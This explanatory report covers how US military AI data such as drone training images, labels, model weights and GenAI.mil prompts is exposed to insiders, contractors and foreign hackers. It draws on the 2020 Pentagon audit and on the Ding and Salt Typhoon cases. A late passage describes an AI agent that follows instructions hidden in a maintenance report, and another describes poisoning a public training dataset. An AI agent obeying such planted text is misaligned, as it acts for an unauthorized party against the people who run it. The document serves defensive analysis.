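# Threats to military AI data from insiders and outside attackers, and how networks are reviewed for them

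## What AI data is and where a military keeps it

Military AI data is the material from which armed forces build machine-learning models, together with the models themselves and the records of their use. Machine learning makes software from examples. To make software that recognises trucks, engineers run a program over many pictures of trucks, and the program adjusts several million internal numbers until its answers match the correct ones. Someone can therefore alter the software by changing the pictures, or steal it by copying the numbers. Armed forces keep this data on their own networks, on the systems of companies that work for them and in commercial data centres. Employees, contractors and automated programs in those places could misuse it, and foreign intelligence services or criminals could try to reach it from outside. Much of what is publicly known about the subject comes from the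 United States, where the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, works under published laws, audits and guidance.

### The parts of AI data

Congress wrote a definition into law in December 2025, in a part of the annual defence act that orders the department to draw up a security framework for AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers any AI or machine-learning system that the department acquires, along with all the components of its development and deployment. It names five kinds:

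- source code;
- the numerical parameters of the trained system, including model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which together determine what it does;
- details of the methods and algorithms that developers used;
- data used in development, such as training examples and the correct answers attached to them;
- software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy.

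The word "including" before the list leaves it open, and the list does not mention the data that people put into a model and get out of it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) tells military organisations to protect this input and output data as well as training data. Together, the law and the guide support a broad definition of AI data as everything engineers build a model from and everything the model holds: training and test data, labels, model weights, training code and settings, and the inputs and outputs of use.

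As well as the department's own staff, the law covers any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with the department, including one that only rents out storage.

### One million drone images

In an invented example, a drone unit collects one million images of roads and bases over several months. The air force wants a detector, a model that finds the vehicles in an image and names their type, so its engineers need labelled images. A contractor's staff draw a box around every vehicle in each image and pick its type from a list. The labelled images go into storage, and a computing cluster (many linked processors) runs through them repeatedly, adjusting the detector's weights until its boxes match the ones people drew. Testers then try the detector on images that the engineers held back from training, and technicians load it onto aircraft.

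| Step | AI data present | Who can touch it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw images with time and place | Drone crew, ground-station technicians | Unclassified military network |
| Labelling | Images and labels | Labellers, their supervisors, the contractor's system administrators | Contractor's own system |
| Storage | The whole labelled set, with earlier versions | Data owner, data engineers, cloud administrators | Commercial cloud approved for sensitive data |
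| Training | Images, labels, code, settings, weights | Data scientists, cluster administrators, automated accounts | Research network |
| Testing | Held-back images, weights, test results | Testers, intelligence analysts | Secret network |
| Use | Weights, live images, detections | Maintenance crews, aircrew, analysts on the ground | Aircraft computer, linked to the secret network |

Some programs can also access the data, through "service accounts" that let them act on behalf of users. In its guide, the Department of Defense tells organisations to restrict these accounts in the same way as human ones. During training, a service account reads all one million images, while a data scientist may open a few hundred.

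The detector, the product of all the flying, labelling and computing, is also the easiest part to carry away because it is small. A detector with 50 million weights, at two bytes a weight, takes up 100 megabytes and fits on any memory stick. The images, at five megabytes each, fill five terabytes, which take hours to move even over a fast connection.

By the time the detector flies, the drone unit, the contractor, the cloud provider and the cluster may each also hold a copy of the images. Wiping the aircraft's computer would remove one copy of the weights but none of the images. The guide therefore extends disposal to a model's data, weights, test results and supporting software. In a cloud, the owner destroys stored data by destroying the encryption keys.

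### Networks, contractors and clouds

The US military separates its networks by how sensitive their data is. Its everyday network handles unclassified work, including controlled unclassified information, which Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) describes as sensitive material that needs specific safeguards. SIPR carries secret material and JWICS carries top secret material. Special access programs have further barriers, and their members need separate permission for each program. Laboratories and supercomputing centres have their own research networks, built to move very large files. A training cluster may also be disconnected from every other network, which is known as an air gap, or occupy an isolated segment of one.

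Contractors work on systems they own and run, under security terms in their contracts. For commercial clouds, the Department of Defense uses numbered impact levels. According to its guide, level 2 is for public information, level 4 for controlled unclassified information, level 5 for unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and level 6 for secret material. A cloud service with the civilian government's standard approval qualifies for level 2 without further work, but must add military safeguards to go higher.

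In the drone example, the data moves up these levels from an unclassified network to a secret one. Keeping the networks separate makes it hard for an outsider to reach the secret network directly. It protects much less against a label that somebody falsified at the contractor, because the detector has already been trained on that label when it is moved to the secret network.

The department protects its systems with security controls, which are required safeguards such as login rules or log review. System owners usually take these from a catalogue published by the US standards institute NIST. An authorization to operate is a senior official's formal decision that a system may run and that its organisation accepts the remaining risk.

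That decision covers the place where data is kept more than the data itself. Under the guide, the cluster needs an authorization but the detector does not. Cybersecurity staff assess the detector and add their evidence to the cluster's file. They typically need no new authorization for it, although the official in charge can demand one. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026) applies similar logic to tools that units build on shared platforms, including the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System. A tool that stays within the platform's authorization needs no additional cybersecurity action. This spares units months of paperwork, but each official judges only one of the places the images pass through. Oversight of the images across all those places falls to the data's owner, and there may be no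 owner who knows where the images have gone.

### GenAI.mil and the data that staff create

Office staff now produce AI data as a by-product of ordinary work, unlike engineers, who collect drone images on purpose. The largest current example is GenAI.mil, the Department of War's platform for commercial chatbots. The department opened it to military personnel, civilians and contractors on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, according to its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government on 31 August 2026, both at impact level 5.

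By June 2026, the Department of War had counted more than 1.6 million users of the platform, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September a senior official put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom use generative AI nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than that total. The 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, since it had already appeared in the department's August announcement.

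When a Marine uploads a maintenance report to GenAI.mil and asks for a summary, the platform keeps a history of the conversation. It also offers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents a user has supplied and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) lists both functions. Neither changes the model's weights. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promises that data on the platform stays in the government environment and does not train its "public or commercial models", but that wording does not rule out training a model for government use alone.

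The store of data grows even when no model is being trained, and its contents have become more sensitive. An Army memo of August 2025 requires system owners to retain and secure prompts and AI-generated content as official records, ExecutiveGov reported. In January 2026 the Marine Corps barred personal data from GenAI.mil. By late November the platform's authorization allowed 36 categories of it, including Social Security numbers, biometrics and passport details, according to Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a help page for Marines. Classified information and health records are still barred, but "medical information" is a permitted category, so users have to distinguish it from health records before entering anything.

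Harper reported that the same officials want to extend the leading commercial models to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programs. Staff inputs would then accumulate there too.

### What can go wrong, in exact terms

Security specialists sort harm to data by the property it damages. Confidentiality means only authorized people and programs can read the data. A labeller who takes drone images home breaches confidentiality. Integrity means nobody has changed or destroyed the data without authority. Someone who relabels 2,000 tanks as trucks breaches integrity. Availability means authorized users can get the data when they need it. If an attacker encrypts the cluster's disks a week before the detector is due, the images may still be secret and correct, but the engineers cannot use them. According to the Department of Defense guide, confidentiality and integrity are often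 the main objectives for AI systems, but forces in the field also depend on timely answers.

Four further terms describe how close the harm has come, and reports of security problems often confuse them. A threat is a person, group or event that could do harm, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants to know which vehicles the detector misses. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could use, such as the single shared password that protects the contractor's image store. An exposure is a state in which someone without authority could read, change or destroy data, whether or not anyone has. The contractor's store is exposed for six weeks if a departing employee can still use the password for that long. A compromise is an event in which someone without authority reads, changes or destroys data, or someone with access misuses it, as when the former employee logs in and downloads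 40,000 images.

Investigators need records to determine whether exposed data was compromised. If the contractor logged every download, an investigator can check whether anyone took the images. Without those logs, the investigator can establish that the images were exposed for six weeks but may never learn whether anyone took them. An absence of known compromises can therefore reflect either good security or missing logs.

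### Does a public dataset need protecting?

Suppose the engineers add 200,000 street photographs from a public dataset to the drone images. Some of the projects that the Pentagon's inspector general audited in 2020 did use public data. The wording of section 1513 covers the photographs, because the U.S. Congress included data used in a system's development and made no exception for public data. A reader might object that nobody can keep a public photograph secret, so money spent on guarding it is wasted.

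The objection is right about the confidentiality of the photographs but wrong about their integrity. Anyone who alters the engineers' copy changes what the detector learns, as with the drone images, and with a public dataset an attacker can also tamper with the source before the engineers download it. The engineers can easily guard against part of this problem by computing a cryptographic hash of their copy, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel does, and checking it before each training run. The hash reveals any change after the download, but it cannot show that the source was clean. Availability also matters, because a publisher can withdraw a dataset, and engineers who kept no copy could then neither repeat the training nor investigate a fault.

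Once the detector is trained, the list of datasets it learned from also needs to be kept secret, and can be more sensitive than any dataset on it. An opponent who knew which photographs were used could download the same ones, train a similar detector and practise hiding vehicles from it.

The Department of Defense guide tells planners to consider the risk of aggregation, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive together. Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, cites a warning from Pentagon officials that a generative model could combine unclassified training material and unintentionally output classified information. The danger is smaller for a vehicle detector, which outputs only boxes and labels. But the weights of a chatbot trained on thousands of public documents about bases and supply routes might need a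 higher classification than any of those documents.

The public photographs therefore need protection once a military model depends on them, though not in the same way as the drone images. The law calls for security in proportion to the risk of theft or tampering. In the example, that could mean leaving the photographs in a level 2 cloud, since they are already public, and keeping their hash and the list of training datasets on the secret network with the weights.

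## What the 2020 Pentagon audit found

From April 2019 to March 2020, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), its internal watchdog, examined how the military and its contractors protected the data behind six AI projects. Its report, *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (DODIG-2020-098, 2020), describes the six sites as they were during that period. Three of the projects used public data or had not yet received any military data, so the auditors and the staff they visited argued repeatedly over whether such data needed protection.

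The auditors first planned to look for gaps in the governance, protection and ownership of AI data. They soon learned that the department had no common AI framework and that its organisations were each running their own projects. They then decided to examine how much progress the department had made on a framework and whether its organisations had put security controls in place to protect AI data from internal and external cyber threats.

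### Six projects out of 446

The auditors started from a list of 456 AI projects that the department's cost-assessment office had begun compiling a year earlier. Some of those projects had ended, so the auditors asked the organisations for current information and arrived at a list of 446. They sorted these into six categories: Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, defence agencies, and research and academia. Within each category, they shuffled the projects with Excel's random-number function and chose the first one. If it did not meet the legal definition of AI or contained no Defense Department data, they moved on to the next.

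The process led the auditors to the Army's Intelligence and Information Warfare Directorate, the Marine Corps Directorate of Analytics and Performance Optimization, the Naval Information Warfare Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory. They also reviewed two contractors, one working for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) and one for the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which develops prototypes. The auditors evidently applied their rule about Defense Department data loosely, given what they later found at the Army, Navy and Air Force sites.

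Shuffling kept the auditors from picking weak sites on purpose, but they reviewed only one project per category, which is little evidence about the other 440. Three of the six sites did not monitor their users properly. The auditors call the sample nonstatistical, and even if it had been a simple random sample, the true share of sites with this problem could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, at the 95% confidence level. The total of 446 is also uncertain, because staff disagreed about what counts as AI. A technical manager at the Air Force laboratory listed a missile project as AI, but the project's manager said it used predefined flight formations and was not AI.

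### The weaknesses, site by site

At the six sites, the auditors interviewed project managers, system administrators and security officers, and checked some settings and equipment directly. They looked at how people logged in, how staff found and fixed vulnerabilities, how systems stored and sent data, and who had physical access to it. They assessed the military sites using the NIST catalogue of controls and the contractors using SP 800-171, a related NIST list for companies that hold sensitive government information. The department applies both documents to AI projects as it does to any other IT, though neither is specific to AI.

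| Weakness | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force | DTRA contractor | SCO contractor | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak passwords or no multifactor login | | X | | X | X | | 3 |
| No virus scans of subfolders | | | | | | X | 1 |
| No scans for vulnerabilities | | | | | X | | 1 |
| No proper monitoring of user activity | X | X | | | | X | 3 |
| Idle systems that did not lock in time | | | | X | X | X | 3 |
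| Gaps in physical security | X | X | X | | X | X | 5 |
| **Weaknesses at the site** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Multifactor login requires users to prove their identity with something in addition to a password, such as a card or token. Every site had weaknesses, and the two contractors accounted for half of them.

Of the audit's findings, the failure to monitor users is the most relevant to insider threats. According to the auditors' summary, two of the four services' sites, the Army's and the Marine Corps's, did not set up their networks and systems to generate activity reports, and did not review them for malicious or unusual activity. One contractor also generated no activity reports, and according to the detailed findings, SCO's contractor did not monitor its users.

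The public version of the audit redacts much of the passage on monitoring, including what exactly the administrators failed to do and when the Army's administrator said reviews could take place. It also redacts the project names, the physical safeguard that several sites lacked, and how many minutes one contractor's workstations stayed unlocked. The redactions matter most for the Army site, which the auditors acknowledge elsewhere had a process for monitoring users. They seem to have objected that nobody used it regularly, which is a milder criticism than the summary suggests.

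The Marine Corps site passed one check that is also relevant to insider threats. The auditors compared the network's users with the project's roster and the list of authorized users. Every user was authorized and had privileges that matched their job.

### Why staff thought the data was safe

The chief analyst at the Marine Corps site told the auditors that its network faced no internal or external threats, because the systems were not connected to the internet and he trusted the people on the project. The auditors answered that authorized staff could easily commit theft, sabotage or espionage. Disconnecting a network from the internet keeps many outsiders away but does not stop authorized staff from misusing it. The auditors also found the master key to the site's server room unattended on a desk, where anyone could have picked it up and bypassed the card reader on the door. The chief analyst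 said he had forgotten to lock the keys away.

The Air Force laboratory kept its project on a network outside the Defense Department, without multifactor login or adequate automatic locking. Staff said that the data was public and needed no protection, and that they would move the project to a military research network if the data became sensitive. That plan would work only if someone noticed the change in time. The auditors worried that the project would gradually collect sensitive material while the weak login stayed in place.

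Small teams were another reason. The Marine Corps administrator said the site had no full-time administrator for the work. The Army project had the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff, with another 1.5 for system administration and security. At SCO's contractor, a director said he reviewed new employees' activity every quarter, which would miss a long-serving engineer who had started copying files. The auditors said administrators should monitor everyone regularly to catch unauthorized access and leave evidence for investigators.

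Some faults came from settings that nobody had checked. SCO's contractor had configured its workstations to lock after 15 minutes without use, but the auditors found that they did not lock, and the administrator had never confirmed that the setting worked. The contractor fixed it during the visit. The same administrator was unsure whether the company's antivirus tool could scan subfolders.

DTRA's contractor told the auditors that it had not scanned its network for vulnerabilities because it had set no date for installing the scanning software on its workstations. DTRA later said instead that the contractor scanned its network weekly but had left out some equipment. It also said that the login and locking faults affected a few machines used for machine-learning computations. Because of redactions, it is unclear whether these were the machines left out of the scans. If they were, the contractor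 was maintaining security on its ordinary computers but had missed the ones that held the AI work.

### When public data becomes military data

Staff who cited their data being public as a reason for less protection had no official guidance on when that reason would stop applying. The lead engineer of the Army project said the biggest governance problem was the lack of a security classification guide, which tells staff what project information is classified and at what level. He found it hard to tell when public information used to build AI becomes Defense Department data and needs more protection.

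The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department had set up in 2018 to coordinate its AI work, was supposed to write that guide but had not done so by March 2020. The auditors also wanted the center to provide a standard definition of AI, a reliable inventory of projects, a shared store for data and tools, legal and privacy standards, and a strategy for joint work on similar projects. Its officials replied that they had put hiring, early projects and ethical principles first, and that they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI across the department until October 2019.

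The department's chief information officer, answering for the center, agreed that AI needed security guidance but wanted it to cover only data that the center produced or explicitly modified. Data from other organisations would stay under those organisations' rules. The auditors rejected this because the law called for guidance on all AI-related activities. In the drone example, the narrower guide would cover the labelled set and the weights but leave the raw images to the drone unit's rules. The public street photographs have no military owner, so no military organisation's own rules would apply to them.

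### Objections from the people inspected

Major General John George, whose command ran the Army site, agreed with the recommendations but disputed the findings behind them. He wrote that the project might not represent the whole Army and that it was not handling classified or controlled unclassified data. Many of the safeguards would be required only once it handled such data. According to George, the auditors had said at their closing briefing that they would treat the weaknesses as points to consider, not findings, until the site processed classified data.

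The auditors replied that the project's leader expected the project might later use classified or controlled data, and that monitoring had to be regular and cover everyone. They did not respond to the point about the briefing. George was right that one project cannot represent the whole Army. The auditors have the better case on timing, because engineers can load sensitive images onto a system in an afternoon, and nobody can then go back and record what users did the week before.

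The Navy disputed the finding on physical security, the only weakness reported at its site. Its deputy chief for information warfare said that the site's equipment was rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. At those ratings, the safeguard the auditors wanted was optional. The auditors replied that, under department rules, organisations must add controls where local risks call for them. They also noted that the site was building a cloud environment to hold military data from other AI projects. They revised their text slightly but kept the finding.

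The Navy's reading of the minimum requirements seems fair for a site that did not yet hold military data. But the auditors were judging the site as the data store it was about to become, where one intruder could reach the data of several projects.

SCO's director resisted a similar demand at the office's contractor. Guards were on duty around the clock, badge readers logged each person's entry, and SCO's security staff had judged that the extra safeguard was not worth its cost. The auditors replied that badge records don't show anyone who gets in without using a card, and that guards patrolling outside do not watch authorized people inside. They asked SCO either to add the safeguard or to sign a document accepting the risk.

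### Exposure without a confirmed compromise

The auditors found security weaknesses at every site but reported no compromise. They warned that malicious actors could exploit them to steal information about some of the country's most valuable AI technologies.

Sites that did not review activity would also have had difficulty showing that nothing had happened. SCO's director reported that monitoring had found no abnormalities at the contractor since the audit. This is mildly reassuring about the months after August 2019, when the contractor was correcting the fault, but it is not evidence about the time before.

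The auditors wrote far more about theft than about altered data. Their section on consequences covers stolen and disclosed information, and how its loss could endanger troops or help an adversary. They mention tampering in passing, such as when they note that an unlocked server room would let someone interfere with the servers. Better logins and locked racks make data harder to steal and to change, but the auditors reported no test of whether anyone had changed a label or swapped an image. A site could have passed every check in the table with a corrupted training set. The director of the Army's AI task force asked for protections against weaknesses that ordinary IT systems do not have. The auditors replied that a classification guide should address this, although such a guide mainly tells people what to keep secret.

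### What became of the recommendations

The auditors made 34 recommendations, counting each addressee separately. When they published the audit in June 2020, they had closed three. Another 23 were "resolved", the inspector general's term for recommendations on which managers had agreed to act or had proposed a suitable action. The remaining eight were unresolved, including all five addressed to the Navy, which had disputed the finding without answering the recommendations.

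The auditors often asked for documents to close a recommendation, so closure does not always mean that an inspector rechecked the system. For example, the Air Force promised a memorandum reminding its officials to follow existing security guidance. The auditors said they would close their recommendation to the Air Force on monitoring once they had received the memorandum and verified that it covered monitoring.

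DoD OIG lists three of the audit's recommendations as open, covering strong passwords and multifactor login, regular monitoring for unusual activity, and the security of server rooms, racks and keys. The public list does not name the service responsible, but it is probably the Marine Corps. These three were the only recommendations still open for the Marine Corps in 2020, and their reference numbers end in 2, which matches the Marine Corps' place in the auditors' list of services.

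Before the audit came out, the Marine Corps said it had fixed weaknesses by requiring strong passwords on the closed network's laptops, monitoring the servers daily and keeping the master key in a safe. The auditors wanted written proof. The entries still open on the list could mean that the proof never arrived or that the weaknesses persisted, but the list does not show which.

### Who checks the contractors

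The auditors attributed the contractors' weaknesses to the contracting offices, which had not verified compliance with SP 800-171 before awarding the contracts or during the work. A July 2019 audit by the same inspector general had found the same failure involving other contractors. It had also found that contracting offices did not track which companies held controlled unclassified information.

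The Defense Threat Reduction Agency replied that contracting officers lacked the technical knowledge to check vendors' security, and its cybersecurity staff said they did not have the resources to evaluate every vendor. The director of the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) said the Department of the Interior had awarded the contract on the office's behalf, although SCO remained responsible for security under the contract.

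The department's wider response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a tiered programme it established in 2019, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). In the first phase, contractors assess themselves. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have added external assessments for certain companies handling controlled unclassified information. Accredited outside assessors would have certified companies at level 2, and a government assessment centre would have examined those at level 3, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

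On 13 July 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended the second phase of CMMC and began a 60-day review of the whole programme. A companion memo told contracting officers to remove outside and government assessments from solicitations, Byte Back (2026) reported. Self-assessments stayed compulsory. The department called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with its need to add suppliers quickly (Faegre Drinker, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements*, 2026). More than 100,000 contractors would eventually have needed an assessment, and there were comparatively few assessors, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Davies also cited the cost to small businesses.

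The review drew more than 1,100 written responses, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, Harper reported in September in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). The assessors asked how anyone would now prove that companies were following the rules. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. By late October the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

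During the pause, the department is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led ones. The 2020 audit suggests what self-assessment can miss. DTRA's contractor knew that it was not scanning some of its equipment and could have reported this. But SCO's contractor believed that its workstations locked after 15 minutes, so an honest self-assessment would have recorded the control as working. A visitor found the fault by watching an idle screen.

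Davies criticizes certification for a different reason, that it assesses security at a single moment while threats keep changing. For example, an inspector who came a day earlier might have found the Marine Corps key in the safe instead of on the desk. This is a reason to check more often, and it applies equally to a company's annual self-assessment and an outside inspection.

Harper reported that contractors also told the department it marks controlled unclassified information inconsistently. The Army engineer had run into much the same problem in 2019. In the drone example, a labelling company that receives a million unmarked images may not realise that SP 800-171 applies to them, and would then omit the system storing them from its self-assessment.

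## Internal and external actors, and the cases between them

The chief analyst at the Marine Corps site told the 2020 auditors that he felt safe because the network was disconnected and he trusted his colleagues. Those reasons address strangers on the internet and disloyal employees, but many of the people and programs that could harm AI data are neither. Some work for a supplier, some recently left the job, and some use a password stolen from an honest employee.

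### Who counts as an insider

*The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), a Department of Defense instruction in force since 20 December 2024, defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorized access to the department's information, facilities, networks, people or other resources. An insider becomes an insider threat by committing an act against law or policy, "wittingly or unwittingly", that causes or might cause harm. Harm includes the degradation of information as well as its loss, so a labeller who falsifies labels counts as much as one who steals images. The definition of an insider also covers former staff, such as a data scientist who left the drone programme last month.

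The instruction replaced a directive that expressly included contractors whose agreements gave them authorized access (Department of Defense, 2014). The current version covers contractors through the words "any person". Its glossary narrows this coverage by defining authorized access as holding an active card, pass or other credential from a department organisation. Read literally, that excludes people who see military data only on a company's own computers, with a login the company issued.

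The instruction's definition of insiders also leaves out programs. The service account that reads all one million drone images can do harm through access that somebody gave it, so a practical definition has to include software. The instruction has no entry for outsiders, the people and groups who have no access of their own and must break in, go through a supplier or influence material that the military will collect.

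### What insiders could do to the drone images

Suppose 25 labellers each work through 400 drone images a day. They finish the million images in 100 working days, and each handles 40,000, or 4% of the set. A malicious labeller could mark tanks as trucks in those images or photograph the screen, but would not see the other 96% unless the contractor had given labellers more access than they needed. A malicious cloud administrator might reach the whole set, and some administrators can also delete the logs, although copying the set would take hours and somebody might notice.

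Malicious insiders may act for themselves or for someone else. According to the Federation of American Scientists, older department policy used a separate term, "counterintelligence insider threat," for an authorized person who uses their access on behalf of a foreign intelligence entity, which could be a government or a private group.

A careless insider intends no harm and often thinks the shortcut is allowed. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the acting director of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The director had a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to use it. In the drone example, a data scientist might upload 3,000 images to a commercial service to compare its answers with the detector's.

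Carelessness can also damage data integrity. If a labeller misreads the guidance and marks every tank under a camouflage net as a truck, the detector learns the same error as it would from a saboteur's labels. The case falls outside the department's definition of an insider threat if the labeller has broken no law or policy.

An outsider may also steal an honest insider's account. The thief can then do whatever the account permits, such as changing labels with a labeller's login or copying the weights with a data scientist's. The logs will show the employee's account name, so an investigator who relies on that alone will accuse the wrong person.

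### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Public evidence about insiders who steal AI secrets comes mostly from companies. The military's best-known recent leaker, the Air National Guardsman Jack Teixeira, took intelligence documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, took thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. When police arrested him in March 2024, he faced four counts of trade secret theft, and prosecutors said he had been secretly working with two companies based in China, according to Fortune (2024). A federal jury later convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the verdict came on 29 January 2026 and that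 the documents concerned AI chip technology Ding wanted for a start-up in China.

In the 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued unnoticed for about a year. Google detected a further upload in December 2023. Later that month the company learned that Ding had presented himself to investors as the head of his own firm, and its staff searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. A colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a US office while he was in China, so the door records falsely showed him at work there.

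Google's logs therefore held evidence of the copying for about a year and a half before anyone acted on it. Investigators could still use them to reconstruct events that nobody had noticed at the time. At the Marine Corps site in 2019, where systems generated no activity reports, a similar search might have found nothing.

One conviction at a technology company shows that an employee with ordinary access can copy AI data for months, even at a company with far more security staff than the small teams the auditors visited. This single case can't be used to estimate how often military staff steal such data.

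### Outsiders and the routes they take

An actor is the person or group that wants to obtain or damage the data, and a route is the way they reach it. Investigators often find the route first, from a log or a hacked server, and may never identify the actor with confidence.

A foreign intelligence service could try to defeat the drone detector in several ways. It could break into the research network through an unpatched server. It could go through a supplier, for instance by hacking the labelling company or hiding malicious code in a software package that the engineers install. Or it could poison the public street-photograph dataset by adding altered pictures before the engineers download it. This would leave no trace of an intruder on any military network, since the engineers fetch the altered files themselves. The service could also pay a labeller, in which case an external actor would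 be working through an insider.

An outside attacker's goal affects which property of the data it threatens. Of two Chinese state-linked groups, Salt Typhoon gathers intelligence and Volt Typhoon prepares to disrupt, according to SecureWorld's *Salt Typhoon Breached U.S. Army National Guard, DHS Memo Reveals* (2025). DiMolfetta's *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026) reports new research that traced a three-year Volt Typhoon operation against government, defence and critical infrastructure networks. A group collecting intelligence would want to learn which vehicles the detector misses, while one preparing for a war might prefer that the computing cluster fail in the war's first week.

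Criminals mostly want money. They would struggle to sell drone images openly, but could lock the cluster shortly before a deadline and demand a ransom. Access to AI also has resale value. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Amazon investigated groups that stole login credentials for commercial AI models and used the stolen accounts to pay for the computing that found more credentials.

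A competitor wants to avoid doing the work itself. In the drone example, the labels alone represent 2,500 days of labour. These motives overlap. The jury in the Ding case found that he had acted both for a business and to benefit the Chinese government. Western officials cited in The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) say China's intelligence services work with a large network of contractors. Beijing denies such allegations.

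### Salt Typhoon in a National Guard network

The clearest recent example of an outside attacker breaching a US military network is Salt Typhoon's intrusion into the Army National Guard of a state that officials have not named. The hackers "extensively compromised" the network between March and December 2024, according to a DHS memo of 11 June 2025 that drew on Defense Department reporting. Defense One reported in *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a 'serious escalation,' experts warn* (2025) that the transparency group Property of the People obtained the memo through a freedom-of-information request.

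Salt Typhoon took administrator credentials, network diagrams, a map of locations across the state and personal information about service members. It also collected data traffic between the network and its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories, including administrator credentials for those networks. With working credentials, the group could have logged in to those networks as if it were an administrator, and a defender watching only for break-ins might have missed it.

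DHS had reason to take that possibility seriously. In early 2024 Salt Typhoon stole configuration files, which record how network equipment is set up, from other government and infrastructure organisations. At least one of the files later helped it compromise a device on another federal agency's network, according to memo passages that MeriTalk published. The National Guard Bureau confirmed to MeriTalk that the group had targeted Guard networks. It said the attack had not stopped the Guard's missions and that it was still investigating the full scope. China's embassy in Washington replied that the United States "has failed to prove" Chinese responsibility, according to Security Magazine's *Salt Typhoon Hacks National Guard Systems* (2025).

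Reports of the intrusion do not mention training data or models. It matters for AI data because the hackers had credentials and nine months to use them. That is long enough to watch the drone team collect images, label them and train a detector, and to learn what each account can change.

Gary Barlet, a former Air National Guard member who works for the security company Illumio, told both outlets that all US forces must now assume their networks are compromised. That goes further than the evidence, since the memo describes one state's network as compromised and others as at greater risk. Barlet's advice may still be prudent for planning, but his company sells products for containing breaches.

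### Labellers, escorted engineers and AI agents

Contract labellers are insiders in practice, since they see the images and decide what the detector will learn. Under US policy, the instruction plainly covers those who work on a department network with a department credential, but the glossary's wording may leave out those who use the contractor's own system.

Under the instruction, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency assesses the insider-threat programmes of cleared contractors, which are companies approved for classified work. A firm that labels unclassified drone images may not need that approval. Its duties would come mainly from its contract and SP 800-171, and it would usually assess itself during the pause in outside certification.

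In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, including systems at impact levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive unclassified data. The engineers described the work to "digital escorts", US personnel with security clearances, who entered the commands for them. Some escorts lacked the technical knowledge to judge what the commands would do, according to ProPublica. Microsoft said its engineers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems. Days after the story appeared, the company stopped using China-based teams for the department's cloud work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review.

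ProPublica documented an exposure and did not report that any engineer had misused the arrangement. But the case is difficult to classify if insiders are defined by authorized access, because the escort had the login while the engineer had the expertise and decided what to do with it. A system log would attribute every command to the escort, a cleared American. An escort who understood the commands would be a real safeguard. Without that understanding, the engineer should count as an insider, because the system's security depends on the engineer's judgement.

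An AI agent with its own login raises a similar problem. Suppose the drone team gives an agent permission to read maintenance reports, find images of newly seen vehicles and add them to the training set. Somebody could hide instructions in a report, and the agent might follow them. The agent would then be acting within its permissions for a person who had none, much like a stolen account, except that no login was stolen.

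The department's instruction does not cover this case because an agent is not a person. SecureWorld reported that CISA revised its insider-threat guide in 2026, for the first time since 2020, and that the new version covers AI agents and machine identities (the accounts that programs use). Covering agents seems better, because when an agent shares its owner's login, its actions look like the owner's. Giving each agent its own login and recording who is responsible for it at least lets an investigator tell the agent's actions from the owner's.

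### A model vendor as a supply-chain risk

A vendor creates the model and may keep hosting or updating it after the military starts to depend on it. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was partly about whether this influence makes a vendor a threat.

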